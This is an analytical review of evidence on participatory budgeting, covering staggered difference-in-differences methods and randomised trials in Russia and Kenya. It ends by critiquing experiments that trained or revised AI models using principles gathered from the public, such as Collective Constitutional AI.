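Newer estimators don't use earlier adopters as controls. Callaway and Sant'Anna, Sun and Abraham, and de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille each developed one. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use untreated observations to predict what would have happened to the adopters had they not adopted. Wooldridge keeps the regression but estimates a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. When C never adopts, comparing A and B with C gives the correct effects, which are two and eight points for A and two points for B. When all three cities have adopted by term 3,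 no untreated city is left for comparison, and these methods can't recover A's eight-point effect without further assumptions.

Faletto (2023), in *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions*, points out that Wooldridge's many extra parameters make the estimates less precise, and proposes a machine-learning method for deciding which parameters to merge. *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) offers tests for whether effects differ enough between groups of adopters to make the simple regression misleading. According to the survey *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), though, negative weights do not necessarily disqualify an estimate, since the parallel-trends assumption is often only an approximation too.

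For Brazil, I worry least about Gonçalves's full sample, where areas that never adopted supply most of the comparisons. Her adopters-only analysis has no such areas and worries me more. If the programme's effects grew over time, part of the drop from the full-sample estimates to the smaller adopters-only ones may be an artefact of the method, rather than a sign that selection bias had inflated the full-sample estimates. I have a separate concern about her matched comparisons, because *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation* (2026) found, in a simulation with a constant effect of 5, that matching before running the regression gave an estimate that was off by about 0.7.

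Most of the newer methods also assume that a place never drops a programme after adopting it, but some Brazilian cities did. The simplest remedy is to count each city as treated from its first adoption onwards. This estimates the effect of starting the programme, whether or not the city kept it.

### Popularity is weak evidence

Participatory budgeting kept spreading around the world while it was disappearing from Brazil, where it had the longest record. Neither trend is strong evidence of whether the programme works, and the Brazilian decline should trouble anyone who treats growth as proof of success.

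The practice spread partly because it could appeal to almost anyone. Ganuza and Baiocchi describe an English organisation that advised supporters to choose their arguments to suit a councillor's politics, and note that both the American aid agency and activists of Hugo Chávez's government promoted the practice in the Andes. In Russia, according to Shkurko and Vukević, governors supported initiative budgeting because it helped them win federal money and showed loyalty to the ruling party. Thousands of adoptions add little to the evidence from a prize-winner if most of the cities copied it. They would be strong evidence if each city had examined the results and decided independently.

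Abandoning a practice doesn't prove that it failed, either. Peiruza-Parga and colleagues followed 90 Catalan municipalities that used the same online platform. Councils inherited a programme from the previous term in 135 cases and dropped it in 42 (31%). They were more likely to drop it when a new mayor from the main centre-left party took over, which may have had nothing to do with how well the programme was working.

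### A register with the failures left in

To calculate a success rate, an evaluator needs to know how many initiatives there were, including those that failed or stopped. Spada's census makes this possible for the larger Brazilian cities because it records which of them were using the programme in every term. No systematic census covers the whole world. Peiruza-Parga and colleagues explain that researchers have studied abandonment less partly because they have to follow many cases over several years.

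The nearest equivalent for AI is an online atlas of 131 projects, described in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026). It combines 95 projects from an earlier review with further cases from research and practice, and focuses mainly on public, civic and humanitarian projects. Each project must involve an AI system and have a documented way for affected people to influence decisions about it. Participation is most common in defining the problem (85 projects) and in governance (72), and much less common in training the model (16) or developing it (9). The atlas therefore has few cases that bear directly on whether public input improves a model's behaviour.

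| What the atlas records | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Start year | 131 |
| At least two corroborating sources | 131 |
| Partner organisations | 95 |
| Top grade for quality of evidence | 98 |
| End year | 29 |

The missing end years matter most here, because a reader can't tell how long 102 of the projects lasted. The atlas lists 79 projects as active and others as completed, pilot, funded, legacy or published cases, but it has no category for failed or abandoned projects. To be included, a project also needed public documentation that was still accessible when Mushkani collected the data, so one whose website had vanished would probably be missing.

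Coverage is uneven too. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and 71 of the projects are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Kenya. He warns that the atlas is not a census and does not show how common participatory AI is. It is useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of participation people have tried, but not for estimating how often public input succeeds. The count of 96 projects that began in 2021 or later is not a good measure of the field's growth either, since older projects have had more time to disappear from the web.

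To be useful for calculating a success rate, a register would have to list each initiative when its organiser announces it, before anyone knows the result. Each entry would name the decision the public was supposed to influence and give a date for reporting back. If a company quietly dropped a consultation, the entry would remain and show that the report was overdue.

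## Randomised trials of participation in local spending

A few research teams have avoided selection bias by choosing at random which places would give residents more say over local spending, so that well-run towns were no more likely than others to get the programme. But the programme may bring money or staff along with participation, and the trial may be too small to measure its main outcome. Both problems affect the two trials closest to participatory budgeting, in Russia and Kenya.

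### Consultants in rural Russia

A Russian law that took effect in January 2006 required rural settlements to hold public hearings before adopting a budget, but no government programme taught officials how to run them. In *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?*, Beuermann and Amelina (2014) tested two kinds of help in 109 settlements across three regions. According to Campbell and colleagues, Beuermann and Amelina were also consultants on the project. Officials in 22 settlements received 36 hours of training in participatory budgeting. Officials in another 22 received the same training plus two full-time consultants for a year. The consultants made sure that each settlement held six meetings, at which residents set priorities, elected delegates, discussed the draft budget and checked on progress. The other 65 received no help.

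The design also made it possible to check for spillover, since officials from neighbouring settlements could have attended the training sessions. Some of the 65 comparison settlements were in the same districts as settlements that received help, and the rest were in districts where no settlement did. Beuermann and Amelina found no clear difference between these two groups, so spillover probably did not distort the results.

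Training alone had no detectable overall effect. None of the settlements given only training produced the action plan that completes the planning stage, while all 22 with consultants did. The training result therefore shows that a course is not enough to get participatory budgeting started, but it does not test whether participatory budgeting works.

The next table gives the effects of training plus consultants. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 10% threshold or better.

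| Outcome in 2007 | Comparison settlements | Effect, all regions | Effect in Penza | Effect in the other two regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who attended a public meeting | 55% | +1 point | +13 points† | −10 points |
| Index of local decision-making (standard deviations) | 0 | +0.15† | +0.38† | −0.03 |
| Residents' top three priorities that officials shared | 68% | +8 points | +20 points† | −1 point |
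| Local revenue per person | $48 | +$33† | +$37† | +$30† |
| Spending per person on housing and utilities, including roads and waste | $17 | +$17 | +$30† | +$3 |
| Satisfaction with local services (standard deviations) | 0 | +0.08 | +0.37† | −0.14 |

Beuermann and Amelina conclude that participation rose overall, but attendance did not. The gain was in the index, which averages five survey answers after putting them on a common scale:

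index = average of (answer − comparison mean) / comparison standard deviation.

Combining the five outcomes into one test is sensible, but four of the five questions asked for opinions. The only answer that changed significantly on its own was that more residents thought the settlement's administration held real power, which concerns the power of local officials at least as much as that of residents.

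The extra revenue is more impressive, at 70% above the comparison settlements. Beuermann and Amelina interpret it as a greater willingness to pay tax. I doubt this, because revenue rose almost as much outside Penza, where residents thought no better of local decision-making than before. The consultants had training in fiscal planning, and the settlements had just gained full control of land and property taxes. Having two consultants full-time may have helped a small office collect what people owed. The treatment combined participation with skilled labour. To separate their effects, some settlements would need consultants who worked on the accounts and held no meetings.

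### How far to trust the result from Penza

Penza's settlements had governed themselves for ten years, while those in the other two regions, Adygea and Perm, had only just elected their first governments. Beuermann and Amelina conclude that participatory budgeting works where local government is already experienced. They chose the regions to test this, so the result is more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards, although the paper mentions no pre-analysis plan. The gains in satisfaction were also concentrated in the services that residents had ranked highest, as one would expect if the process worked.

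However, only nine settlements in Penza had consultants, and they were in just three districts. With so few, the first step is to test whether the effects in Penza and elsewhere differ by more than chance would explain. Finding that one effect is significant and the other is not doesn't show this. For satisfaction, the two effects differ by 0.51 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance between repetitions of a study, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.) For shared priorities, the gap is 21 points with a standard error of 14, which chance could easily produce.

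The two subgroup results also depend on each other. Of the 22 settlements with consultants, nine were in Penza and 13 elsewhere, so the average effect on satisfaction should be about

(9 × 0.37 + 13 × (−0.14)) / 22 ≈ 0.07,

close to the 0.08 in the table. Anyone who accepts the full gain in Penza should also ask why satisfaction appeared to fall in the other regions. Beuermann and Amelina suggest that the new governments had too many reforms to handle at once. Another possibility is that chance raised one figure and lowered the other, and that the true effects are closer together.

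I would not rely on the spending result. The paper reports a standard error of six cents for the $30 gain. An estimate based on nine settlements and Penza's 27 comparison settlements could be that precise only if spending per person, after adjustment for its earlier level, typically varied by about 16 cents between settlements. I doubt that road and housing budgets were so uniform.

Even a precise result for Penza would not show that experience caused it. Nobody assigned experience at random, and Penza was the only experienced region in the trial. It was also much poorer than Perm, ranking 69th of Russia's 89 regions in output per person, while Perm ranked 16th. The theory is worth testing again in a trial with several experienced regions.

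### A health project for every village

In *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, Touchton and Grillos (2026) report on a newer trial in Kenya, in which participatory budgeting reduced infant mortality by 22%. Touchton co-wrote two of the Brazilian studies, and Grillos ran the Nairobi laboratory experiment. They worked in Elgeyo-Marakwet, a county of about 2,000 villages, and selected 200 at random within its wards, with at least one from every sublocation (a small administrative area). They randomly assigned each selected village to one of three procedures and used the remaining 1,800 or so as the comparison.

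Each of the 200 villages received a health project worth about $1,000, chosen from a list that included water pipes, latrines, handwashing stations, water filters and maternal clinics. In the consultation villages, the researchers surveyed about 150 households and picked the most popular item, without a meeting. In the voting villages, residents came to a meeting and chose by secret ballot with little discussion. In the deliberation villages, trained facilitators led a discussion aimed at consensus before the ballot.

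| Procedure | Villages | Infant deaths per 1,000 births, before | After | Change beyond that in comparison villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,800 | 14.4 | 13.5 | n/a |
| Consultation | 67 | 14.1 | 11.6 | −1.6 |
| Voting | 67 | 15.3 | 10.3 | −4.1 |
| Deliberation | 66 | 14.9 | 9.6 | −4.4 |

Touchton and Grillos put the reductions at 27% for voting and 29% for deliberation. The difficulty is that the 200 villages received a project as well as a say in choosing it. Write Y(1,1) for a village's infant mortality with participation and the project, Y(0,1) for its mortality with the project alone, and Y(0,0) for its mortality with neither. The trial then measures

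E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(0,0)] = { E[Y(1,1)] − E[Y(0,1)] } + { E[Y(0,1)] − E[Y(0,0)] }.

The first bracket is the effect of participation and the second is the effect of the project. Random assignment makes the estimate of their total reliable, but it cannot separate the two effects because no village received a health project that officials had chosen.

The second bracket would matter less if the comparison villages had received equivalent projects. Touchton and Grillos say that county funding was equal in both groups and that they set the $1,000 to match the county's yearly development spending in a village. They don't make clear whether the project replaced that spending or added to it. If it added to it, the 200 villages had about twice as much money. Even if the totals were equal, the treatment combined participation with two other differences. The 200 villages had to spend their money on health,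 while the county could spend the comparison villages' share on roads. A research organisation, Innovations for Poverty Action, also coordinated delivery and finished every project within six months.

Comparing the procedures with each other better isolates their effects, because all 200 villages received the same kind of project. Consultation comes close to a project without participation, since residents only answered a survey. On that reading, the project accounts for most of the 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000, and holding a meeting accounts for a further reduction of 2.5 to 2.8 per 1,000.

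Some participation probably reached the comparison villages too. The World Bank's *Participatory Budgeting in Kenya Piloting New Techniques for Project Monitoring* lists Elgeyo-Marakwet among the counties the Bank helped to run participatory budgeting, and Touchton and Grillos date the county's own ward-level process to 2015. The measured effect would then be smaller than the effect of participation compared with no participation.

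Governments and donors are more likely to read the policy brief, *Designing Participation for Better Health Outcomes*, than the full report. In the brief, Touchton and Grillos say there was no evidence of elite capture where the process was well run, but the full report mentions that local elites dominated some deliberation sessions. The brief also says the 200 villages "adopted" participatory budgeting, which would lead a careful reader to suspect selection bias, even though random assignment had removed it.

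### Counting rare deaths

The mortality figures come from registers of births and deaths that community health workers keep in each village, checked against health ministry data. They cover 2017 to 2025, with one year of follow-up after each project. Touchton and Grillos report which results were significant, but their text gives no number of births, standard errors or confidence intervals for infant mortality.

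We can estimate the number of deaths from their cost figures. Voting cost about $1,900 in each of 67 villages, or $127,300 in total, and they put the cost per life saved at $9,790, which implies that voting saved 13 lives. If that was 27% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, there would have been about 48 deaths without voting (13 / 0.27). The same calculation for deliberation also gives about 48. At 15 deaths per 1,000 births, each group would have had about 3,200 births.

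Deliberation's advantage over voting is about one fewer infant death, since a 29% reduction in 48 deaths is 13.9 and a 27% reduction is 13.0. Touchton and Grillos acknowledge that this difference is not significant, but still advise governments and donors to invest especially in deliberation.

Counts this small vary considerably by chance. If deaths occur independently, a count that averages 48 has a standard deviation of √48, or about 7, so a group in which nothing had changed would usually have between 34 and 62 deaths. The voting group had about 35, which is within that range. For all three groups together, about 144 deaths would be expected, with a standard deviation of 12, so the reported saving of 30 lives is 2.5 standard deviations. That is reasonable evidence that the whole package had some effect. But the rates before the trial also varied by chance. If the earlier period had a similar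 number of deaths, the standard deviation of the change is about 17, and a saving of 30 lives is only 1.8 standard deviations.

The evidence that deliberation works better than consultation is weaker still. With 3,200 births each, the consultation group would have had about 37 infant deaths after the projects and the deliberation group about 31. The standard deviation of that difference is about 8, so chance could easily produce a gap of six. Touchton and Grillos report that deliberation beat consultation at the 5% threshold, which I can't reconcile with these counts. They also found that infant mortality in deliberation villages fell by 36% among households where mothers had little education, against 24% overall. If those households had half of the expected deaths, the extra 12 percentage points amount to about three infant deaths.

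The way the trial was planned may explain why it recorded so few deaths. Touchton and Grillos assumed 150 respondents in each village when they calculated the smallest effect they could detect. That sample size suits a question every household can answer, such as whether the process was fair, but very few households lose an infant in a given year. The economist Edward Miguel says in Michigan Public's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025) that infant and child deaths are about ten times as common in rural Kenya as in the United States, but still so rare that a precise estimate needs a very large sample.

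### What cash alone achieved

Miguel was speaking about a trial of that size, reported in *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025). The trial covered 653 villages in western Kenya. In randomly chosen villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave every poor household $1,000, about 75% of a household's yearly spending. More than 10,500 households received the money. Infant deaths fell by 48%, from about 40 per 1,000 births to about 21. The main analysis covers 6,347 births, for which about 250 deaths would be expected without the transfers.

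Families decided how to spend the money, and the programme included no public meetings. The trial shows that money alone can greatly reduce infant mortality in rural Kenya, so a fair test of participation has to give the same amount to the groups with and without it.

The project's small budget also makes the result from Elgeyo-Marakwet harder to believe. A $1,000 project shared by at least 150 households comes to less than $7 each, yet the reported effect of deliberation is 60% as large as the effect of giving each household $1,000. An effect that large is still possible, because a clean water supply serves everybody for years, while families spend cash on many things besides health.

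The causes of death are a stronger reason for doubt. Most of the lives that cash saved were of infants who would otherwise have died from complications of pregnancy and birth. Mothers who received cash around the time of birth worked much less and more often gave birth in a hospital. Cash that arrived before a pregnancy began made almost no difference. In the comparison villages, about 23 of every 40 infant deaths occurred in the first month of life, whereas latrines and handwashing stations mainly prevent later infections. If the pattern was similar in Elgeyo-Marakwet and the projects affected only deaths after the first month, those later deaths would have to fall by about 70% for all infant deaths to fall by 29%. The required fall could be smaller, because some villages may have chosen maternal clinics and cleaner water can protect newborns too.

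Walker and colleagues recorded about 155 births per village over more than a decade, or at most 15 a year, which also raises questions about the registers. I estimated 3,200 births in 67 villages, or 48 per village, in what Touchton and Grillos describe as a 12-month period. Either the villages in Elgeyo-Marakwet are much larger, or the estimate of lives saved covers several years. If the villages are of similar size and the period was 12 months, we would expect only about 15 deaths in each group, and one death more or fewer would change the result by seven percentage points.

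The registers may also be incomplete. Walker and colleagues found about 34 infant deaths per 1,000 births across their whole census, close to the United Nations' estimate for Kenya. The registers in Elgeyo-Marakwet show about 14 per 1,000. The county may be healthier, or health workers may miss many deaths. Missing deaths would not bias the comparison if health workers missed the same share everywhere, and Touchton and Grillos think errors are unlikely to differ between the groups. But a research team was active in the 200 villages, and its presence might have changed how carefully people there kept records.

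### Conflicting evidence on investment

Touchton and Grillos found that the three groups of villages chose broadly similar projects. They infer that taking part in the decision made people more willing to act together on health, citing attendance at a "community action day", when residents cleaned and maintained the new facilities. On average, 87 people came in deliberation villages, 74 in voting villages and 51 in consultation villages. But elsewhere in the report they credit deliberation with leading villages to choose better projects, which doesn't fit their finding that the choices were similar.

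Another paper by the same two researchers reports a contrasting result. *Replication Data for: Varieties of Participation and Investment in Local Public Goods* (Grillos and Touchton, 2026) summarises a registered report, a type of article whose methods a journal reviews before the results are known. The report appears to concern the same experiment, which randomly assigned three procedures for choosing village projects in rural Kenya. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, consultation led to more long-run investment in the projects than the procedures with public meetings did.

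The two results might both be right, since one day's attendance is not the same as long-run investment. But I give more weight to the registered report, because the researchers had less freedom to choose a flattering measure and the result went against what they expected. That result also weakens their explanation for the mortality result. If villages that held meetings invested less in their projects over the long run, it is harder to see why fewer of their infants would have died.

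The villages began choosing projects in 2021, while the mortality study ran from March to December 2025, according to *Designing Local Democracy for Health*, a project page from ICLD, the Swedish centre that funded the study. Researchers can reasonably add an outcome later when good records exist. But the result means less if infant mortality was one of many outcomes they could have examined, so a reader should check whether the trial's original registration named it.

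### How a pre-analysis plan works

Casey and colleagues' trial in Sierra Leone tested a programme that combined grants with rules on inclusion. The programme improved local public goods in the short run, and the money is the most likely reason. A pre-analysis plan kept the researchers from reporting selectively on village institutions, which did not durably change. That result suggests that three or four years of inclusive rules are not enough to change who holds power.

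A pre-analysis plan works because researchers make their choices before anyone knows which ones will make the programme look effective. They list the outcomes, group them under a few hypotheses, and say which direction counts as an improvement. They also specify the sample, the regression and any subgroups. Because the plan is public and dated, readers can check the article against it. If three of 60 planned outcomes are significant at the 5% level, readers also know about the other 57 and can see that chance alone would produce about three.

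Researchers may still depart from their plan if they disclose the changes. Walker and colleagues named infant and child mortality as their two main outcomes in advance, but later changed parts of their analysis. They calculated standard errors more cautiously than planned, and they filed an amendment to one statistical method after data collection had begun but before they analysed the data. They also replaced their planned regression on the timing of payments, which implied that cash increased deaths at every stage of pregnancy and so contradicted their overall result. They explained in a footnote that they had concluded the method was biased. I think they were right to replace it, since the comparison of villages clearly shows fewer deaths, though a reader might suspect them of dropping an inconvenient result. People outside the team can judge the change only because the plan recorded the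 original method.

A plan does not fix the other weaknesses in these trials. Even if Touchton and Grillos had planned every step in advance, the project would still have come bundled with the meetings.

### Fuller meetings, similar decisions

Olken's Indonesian experiment avoids the bundling problem. Both groups of villages chose projects within the same programme and only the procedure differed, so extra money can't explain a difference between them. Direct voting made people much more satisfied but changed the projects only a little. In a trial by BenYishay and colleagues, both groups also received aid. Some communities received grants for public projects. In others, each household received vouchers that it could contribute to a public project or exchange, at a discount, for private equipment. The vouchers increased participation, changed how communities used the aid and raised satisfaction.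 But they gave people more than a say in a public decision, because households could also keep some of the benefit for themselves.

Sheely (2014), in *Mobilization, Participatory Planning Institutions, and Elite Capture*, tested the effect of encouraging more people to use an existing planning procedure that few used. The trial took place in Laikipia, in north-central Kenya, where the county council had to ask residents of each ward which projects they wanted. Sheely sorted 14 wards into seven similar pairs. In one randomly chosen ward of each pair, an environmental group he had helped found encouraged people to attend the 2009 planning meeting and ask for better waste management.

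Attendance almost doubled, from an average of 42 people to about 82. The number who spoke more than doubled, and meetings lasted over an hour longer. But the council gave top priority to the residents' first choice in three of the seven mobilised wards, the same number as in the seven others. The environmental group did no better, since waste management was among the top two requests in only one ward. People who had agreed to come apparently asked instead for roads, water and schools, which they wanted more.

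The rules required the council to explain any changes at a public meeting. When Sheely's observers arrived for the meeting, officials postponed it, saying that too few citizens had come. When the observers returned the following week, officials said that the meeting had already taken place. Sheely concludes that it never did, so nobody had to defend the substitutions in public.

He also argues that officials responded to the fuller meetings by changing tactics. The council funded only one project, not two, in three of the mobilised wards and in none of the others, which he reports as significant at the 1% threshold. That overstates the evidence. In four of the seven pairs, the two wards did not differ on this outcome. If mobilisation had no effect, each of the other three pairs was equally likely to go either way, and all three would go against the mobilised ward with probability

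1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, or 12.5%.

Sheely seems to have counted only results more extreme than the one he observed. His main finding doesn't depend on this calculation. But with only 14 wards, the trial could detect a doubling of attendance but not a modest improvement in how well the council followed residents' wishes.

### Participation, influence and welfare

| Trial | What only the treated places received | Did decisions change? | Were people better off? |
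|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (Beuermann and Amelina) | Training and two consultants | Apparently in Penza | More satisfied in Penza |
| Elgeyo-Marakwet (Touchton and Grillos) | A survey or meeting, and a health project | Unknown | Perhaps fewer infant deaths, from the whole package |
| Indonesia (Olken) | A direct vote | A little | More satisfied, before construction |
| Laikipia (Sheely) | Help in getting people to meetings | No clear improvement | Not measured |
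| Sierra Leone (Casey and colleagues) | Grants and rules on inclusion | No lasting change in who decides | More public goods in the short run |

These trials suggest that organisers can get more people to take part and that people usually like having a say. Taking part doesn't automatically give people influence, because officials can still ignore them. None of the five trials shows that participation itself, apart from the money or staff that came with it, made people healthier or richer. This is only weak evidence against such a benefit, since only one trial measured health and it recorded too few deaths to be conclusive.

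We can't infer anything about AI from the sizes of these effects, because a behaviour specification has little in common with a water pipe, but the same design problems arise. A developer that consults the public will probably also hire staff, write new training examples and spend longer testing the model, any of which could improve the model's behaviour. The comparison model should therefore get the same number of new examples and the same amount of staff time and training, with the company's own staff deciding what the examples teach.

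The Russian trial suggests that guidance on consulting the public will change little unless somebody has time to carry it out. The Laikipia trial is a reason not to treat headcounts as evidence of influence. A company that doubles the number of people it surveys has not shown that they influenced anything, and it should have to explain publicly why it rejected what they asked for.

Rare outcomes will be a problem for AI studies too. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm. A million conversations would produce about ten cases, with a standard deviation of about three, so a 29% reduction in harm would be hard to distinguish from chance. Developers can easily measure differences in behaviour by giving two versions of a model the same prompts many thousands of times, but these tests can't show how many people acted on a bad answer and came to harm.

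## Experiments that train or revise AI systems with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained the same language model twice, once on principles from about 1,000 Americans and once on principles written by Anthropic. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, no earlier language model had been trained on principles collected from the public. Because the two versions started out identical, the comparison avoids the selection bias of the Brazilian studies. Its weaknesses are the way staff turned the public's statements into principles and the use of only one set of principles and one model on each side.

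The training method, Constitutional AI, uses a list of written principles. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. The model then learns to give the kind of answer the judge picks.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. About 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

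Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. They could add their own statements after 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes but did not discuss the statements with one another. Staff made decisions at every stage.

| Stage | What staff did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding | Wrote examples to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles | 21 statements |
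| Moderation | Removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements | 275 of 1,127 statements |
| Selection | Ranked statements by agreement across groups and set a cut-off | 95 distinct ideas |
| Rewriting | Merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions | 75 principles |

Moderators followed criteria set in advance, but applying them took judgement. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a list of principles cannot give a chatbot the ability to report anything. That technical reason was fair, but the removal also discarded a view about how a model should treat its users.

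For the selection stage, software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

The cut-off came out at 0.723. A statement with 85% support in both groups would land almost exactly on it, since 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. A statement that all of group A and 70% of group B supported would miss it, even though about 89% of all participants agreed, because group A had 708 members and group B only 386. (The two groups add up to 92 more people than the study recruited.)

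This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes whatever people disagree about. Two of the seed statements were on contested subjects. One said the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful, and the other said it should prioritise marginalised communities. Neither is among the 75 principles. A company has little need of a consultation to learn that people want a model to be honest and polite. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that disagreements stay on the record. So far the only empirical support for this proposal is a computer simulation of the process.

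Huang and colleagues think the seed statements probably made no material difference to the result. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, which reproduces both the seed statements and the final principles, gives some reason to doubt this. One seed statement was that the AI should be "as helpful to the user as possible", and principle 31 uses the same words. Another, about racist and sexist remarks, reappears as part of principle 60. Participants must have voted for these ideas, so they express public opinion, but staff supplied the wording.

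The public's list and Anthropic's each contain 95 distinct ideas, because staff set the cut-off for the public's list to match Anthropic's total. Only about half of the concepts overlap. The public's list has 75 principles and Anthropic's has 58. Staff removed repetition from the public's list but not from Anthropic's, in which the word "harmless" appears six times. Fifteen of Anthropic's principles concern an AI's ambitions, its sense of self or the threat it poses to humanity, compared with about three of the public's. If training draws on every principle equally often, those subjects take up about 26% of the judgements for the model trained on Anthropic's list and 4% for the model trained on the public's.

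Anthropic's list also includes an instruction not to give medical, legal or financial advice, which the public's list doesn't mention. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it describes good behaviour more often than bad. Some of its principles are very vague, such as choosing the response that "has the most good qualities".

### How the two models behaved

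| Measure | Model trained on the public's principles | Model trained on Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

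The human comparisons use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Raters talked to two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means that the higher-rated model should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53.

When judging harmlessness, raters preferred the model trained on Anthropic's principles about 53% of the time, a difference Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. (Their table labels this measure "harmfulness", but their text treats a higher score as better.) The abstract describes the two models as equivalent on these measures. That is reasonable for such a small gap, but the only significant difference in human preference favored Anthropic's principles over the public's.

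Supporters usually cite the bias result. BBQ includes questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two people committed a crime, when the passage doesn't say. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Three of the public's principles encourage that answer by favouring responses that ask for clarification, avoid claims made without high confidence, or admit to having no definite answer. The lower bias may therefore arise because the model is generally more likely to answer "I don't know". Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the larger improvement on disability.

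A test of political opinions is consistent with the first explanation. The public's model gave answers that were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' views, across the range from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. It apparently did so because the public had asked for impartiality.

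The same model gave more informative answers on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote prompts like this one to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

None of the tests measured whether either model followed its own principles. *C3AI* (2025), which reviews such methods, notes that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

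### One text and one model on each side

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each text. Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so even two models trained on the same text will differ. They used the same random seeds (the numbers that fix these elements) for both models, but this has a limited effect because the two runs diverge as soon as the principles lead the judge to a different choice.

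The differences between runs can be large. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compared two sets of answer keys for training a model and repeated each training run with six different seeds. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that with one set of keys, the scores ranged from 0.694 to 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.026. If someone had trained two models with that set and compared them, the typical gap would have been about

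√2 × 0.026 ≈ 0.037,

or nearly four points between models with identical instructions. With the other set the standard deviation was only 0.003. A researcher who trains a single model can't tell which of these situations applies. Repetition solved the problem here, because every run with the second set scored above 0.90 and the two ranges did not come close to overlapping.

In a more extreme case, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained eight small language models from scratch, varying only their random starting values and the order of the data, and three failed to reach normal quality. Results should vary less when a finished model is trained further, as in the 2023 experiment.

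The public's model improved on all nine dimensions of the bias test, but the other eight results add little to the first. All nine scores come from the same two models, and a single tendency to answer "can't tell" would move them together. The chance of winning all nine would be 1 in 512 only if each dimension were an independent coin toss. Claude Instant 1.2, the Anthropic product that the researchers used for reference, did at least as well as the public's model on three of the nine dimensions. Its training makes it a poor control, but it shows that an AI company can lower these scores without consulting the public.

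Repeating the training would deal with only part of the problem. The comparison measures

observed difference = effect of public origin + other differences between the two texts + chance differences between training runs.

Training 100 models on each text would shrink the last term but not the middle one. The 1,002 participants together produced only one text. Different participants, or the same participants with different moderators, might have produced a different one, and another developer's staff would certainly have written different principles. Separating the effect of public origin from the effects of other differences between the texts would require several texts written by the public and several written by developers' staff.

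If an Anthropic employee had written the same 75 sentences, the trained model would have been the same, with the same bias scores. Public input can affect a model only by changing what the text says, so the evidence has to show that the public asks for useful things that staff would leave out. Anthropic's earlier list did leave some of these out, but staff had written it before the experiment and for another purpose. Nobody asked them to write a new list with the same care, format and length as the public's.

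The experiment shows that the method is feasible and suggests that changing the text changes the behaviour. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, goes further and takes the public model's "equivalent, or even superior" performance as pointing towards a more democratic kind of AI alignment, though it warns that the process involves a form of majority rule. The scores don't support the claim about democratic alignment, because a model trained on a better list from any source could score just as well.

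*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had groups of AI agents propose and debate rules in 40 sessions. A separate model then drafted two constitutions for each session, one from the initial proposals alone and one from the later reactions and arguments. The drafter, its instructions and the underlying proposals stayed the same, so differences between the drafts mostly reflected the debate. The paper repeated the drafting with a second model in case the first model's tendencies had affected the results. A developer could run a similar test with people by having one model draft from a set of public statements and, separately, from an equally large set of staff statements. This would remove the differences in length, format and repetition that complicate the 2023 comparison.

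### Fitting the rules to the crowd

In its August 2025 exercise, OpenAI revised its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, and left training for later. Participants' rankings of answers had 80% agreement with those of a model applying the Model Spec, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed with each other. The figure also depends on the ranking model, GPT-5 Thinking, which had already been trained on human preference data. OpenAI accepts that this training probably influenced how the model applied the Model Spec. A simple control would be to have the same model rank the answers without seeing the Model Spec. If agreement fell only to 78%, the Model Spec would account for very little of it.

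OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new rules, and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading every response by hand becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

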